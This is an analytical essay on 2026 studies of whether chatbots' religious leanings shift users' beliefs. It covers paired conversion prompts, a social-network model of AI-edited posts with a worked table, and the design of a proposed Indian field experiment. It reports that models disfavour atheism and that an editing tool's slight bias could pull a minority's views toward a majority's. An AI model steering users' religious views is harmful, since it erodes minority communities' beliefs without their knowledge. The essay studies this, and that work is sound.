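The two AllFaith papers of May 2026 measured what models write but not what readers believe afterwards. They are nonetheless often described as showing that chatbots steer users' beliefs. Axios, for example, reports that the systems "subtly steer people toward some faiths and away from others".

The paper on religious conversion used 182 paired questions, according to Brown. Comparing each conversion with its reverse controls for a model's general tendency to encourage or discourage conversion. If a model responds more favorably to a Hindu becoming a Catholic than to a Catholic becoming a Hindu, the difference must have something to do with the two religions.

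In the paper on omission, Wingate and colleagues did not test whether reading the models' answers changed their survey respondents' beliefs. Someone who receives secular advice on grief might become less religious, or might take the advice and keep going to church.

In both the conversion and editing results, models were unfavourable to atheism in practice. Agreement between two different methods is good evidence that the leaning is real. In countries where nearly everyone has a religion, atheists are also a minority, and models may be less supportive of them than a survey would suggest.

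Experiments on other subjects show that models can change people's opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite studies in which models persuaded people through conversations and targeted messages. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its views. A religion is harder to change than most opinions because it is tied to family, congregation and habits, which a short conversation does not replace.

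But people may trust chatbots with these subjects more than one would expect. The Christian Post mentions Barna Group research in which nearly half of practising Christians in the United States said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth. The sociologist Christopher Helland told Brown that a chatbot's influence grows through repeated use. If he is right, an experiment with a single conversation would underestimate the effect.

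OpenAI concluded from its own data that people use AI "to deepen their understanding of their faith, not to replace it," Christian Today reports. A count of requests by subject cannot establish this. To know whether people's faith became deeper, weaker or different, researchers would have to ask them before and after they used AI.

### How small edits could add up

Even if a language model changes each person's writing only slightly, the changes might grow as people read and respond to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model of a social network. Each person repeatedly updates their opinion to a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts, which an AI tool has edited.

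In the simplest version, the tool turns an opinion x into

f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν,

where ν is the opinion that the tool leaves unchanged and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the writer's opinion survives. If λ is the weight people give to their own starting opinion x₀, and everyone starts with the same opinion, they eventually settle at

x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m].

Suppose the members of a religious minority all start at 0.9 on some question and discuss it only with one another. The majority's opinion is 0.3, and the tool also treats 0.3 as neutral. With m = 0.9, a single edit turns 0.9 into 0.84. The table shows where the minority's opinion ends up.

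| Weight on own starting opinion | Opinion in a post after one edit | Minority's opinion in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The first row shows how a hegemonic worldview could spread. The minority moves by 0.17, nearly three times the effect of one edit, while the majority stays at 0.3. The minority loses more than a quarter of its difference from the majority, even though its members never talk to anyone in the majority.

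The last row shows almost no change. With this formula, the eventual change is larger than the change from a single edit only if λ is below m / (1 + m), which is 47% here. The danger therefore depends on how firmly people hold their opinions, and many people probably hold religious beliefs more firmly than views on, say, the minimum wage. Conversations at home and at a temple or mosque also don't pass through an editing tool, which would weaken the effect further.

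The direction in which opinions move depends on the tool's neutral point, ν. If ν were a secular Western opinion that neither community shared, both would move towards it, and the majority might move further than the minority.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social network data, using edits like those in their experiment, and again found that small biases could produce much larger shifts in average opinion. Other researchers have checked this type of network model against human behaviour. But this study calculated the shifts and did not observe them in a group of people. LinkedIn, the paper's main example of a platform with such a tool, removed it soon after the researchers submitted their work.

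### Measuring a change in tolerance

None of these studies measured whether a minority's views became less common, or whether people became more or less tolerant of other faiths. This lack of evidence is the weakest part of the argument that the models' survey answers lead to harm.

Existing polls are unlikely to show whether the models' views reach their users. Suppose that one Hindu in ten in India regularly discussed religion with a chatbot, and that this made them five percentage points more or less likely to accept a Muslim neighbour. The national figure for Hindus would change by half a point, while the margin of error for Hindus in Pew's survey was three points. Other influences would also hide the effect. The share of Indians who think morality requires belief in God rose between 2019 and 2025, as chatbots spread, so any secular influence from the models was too weak to reverse the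 trend, but nobody knows what the share would have been without them.

Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly gives some Indians an ordinary assistant, others an assistant that presents several communities' views, and a third group no assistant. They would ask all three groups Pew's questions about neighbours, marriage and national identity at the start and again after several months. The assistants should work in Hindi, Tamil and other languages people use at home, and at least one should run on an open-weight model.

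The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 31% in the share of Hindus who would refuse a Muslim neighbour, the researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 0.05² ≈ 1,390

Researchers would need more than 20 times as many Hindus in each group as there were Indians in the whole writing experiment. Asking the same people twice would reduce this number, but researchers would also need enough Muslims, Sikhs and Christians to analyse separately. To see whether opinions spread from users to their friends, they would have to assign whole colleges or neighbourhoods to each version, which would require even more people.

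They should also measure tolerance of other groups separately from movement away from one's own community's views. An assistant that always accepted a Muslim neighbour might make Hindus more tolerant. If the same assistant treated marriage as a purely personal choice, it might also draw young Muslims away from their community's views on marrying outside the faith. Both changes would raise a single "tolerance" score, but many Muslims would see the second as the loss that Shankar and colleagues warned about.
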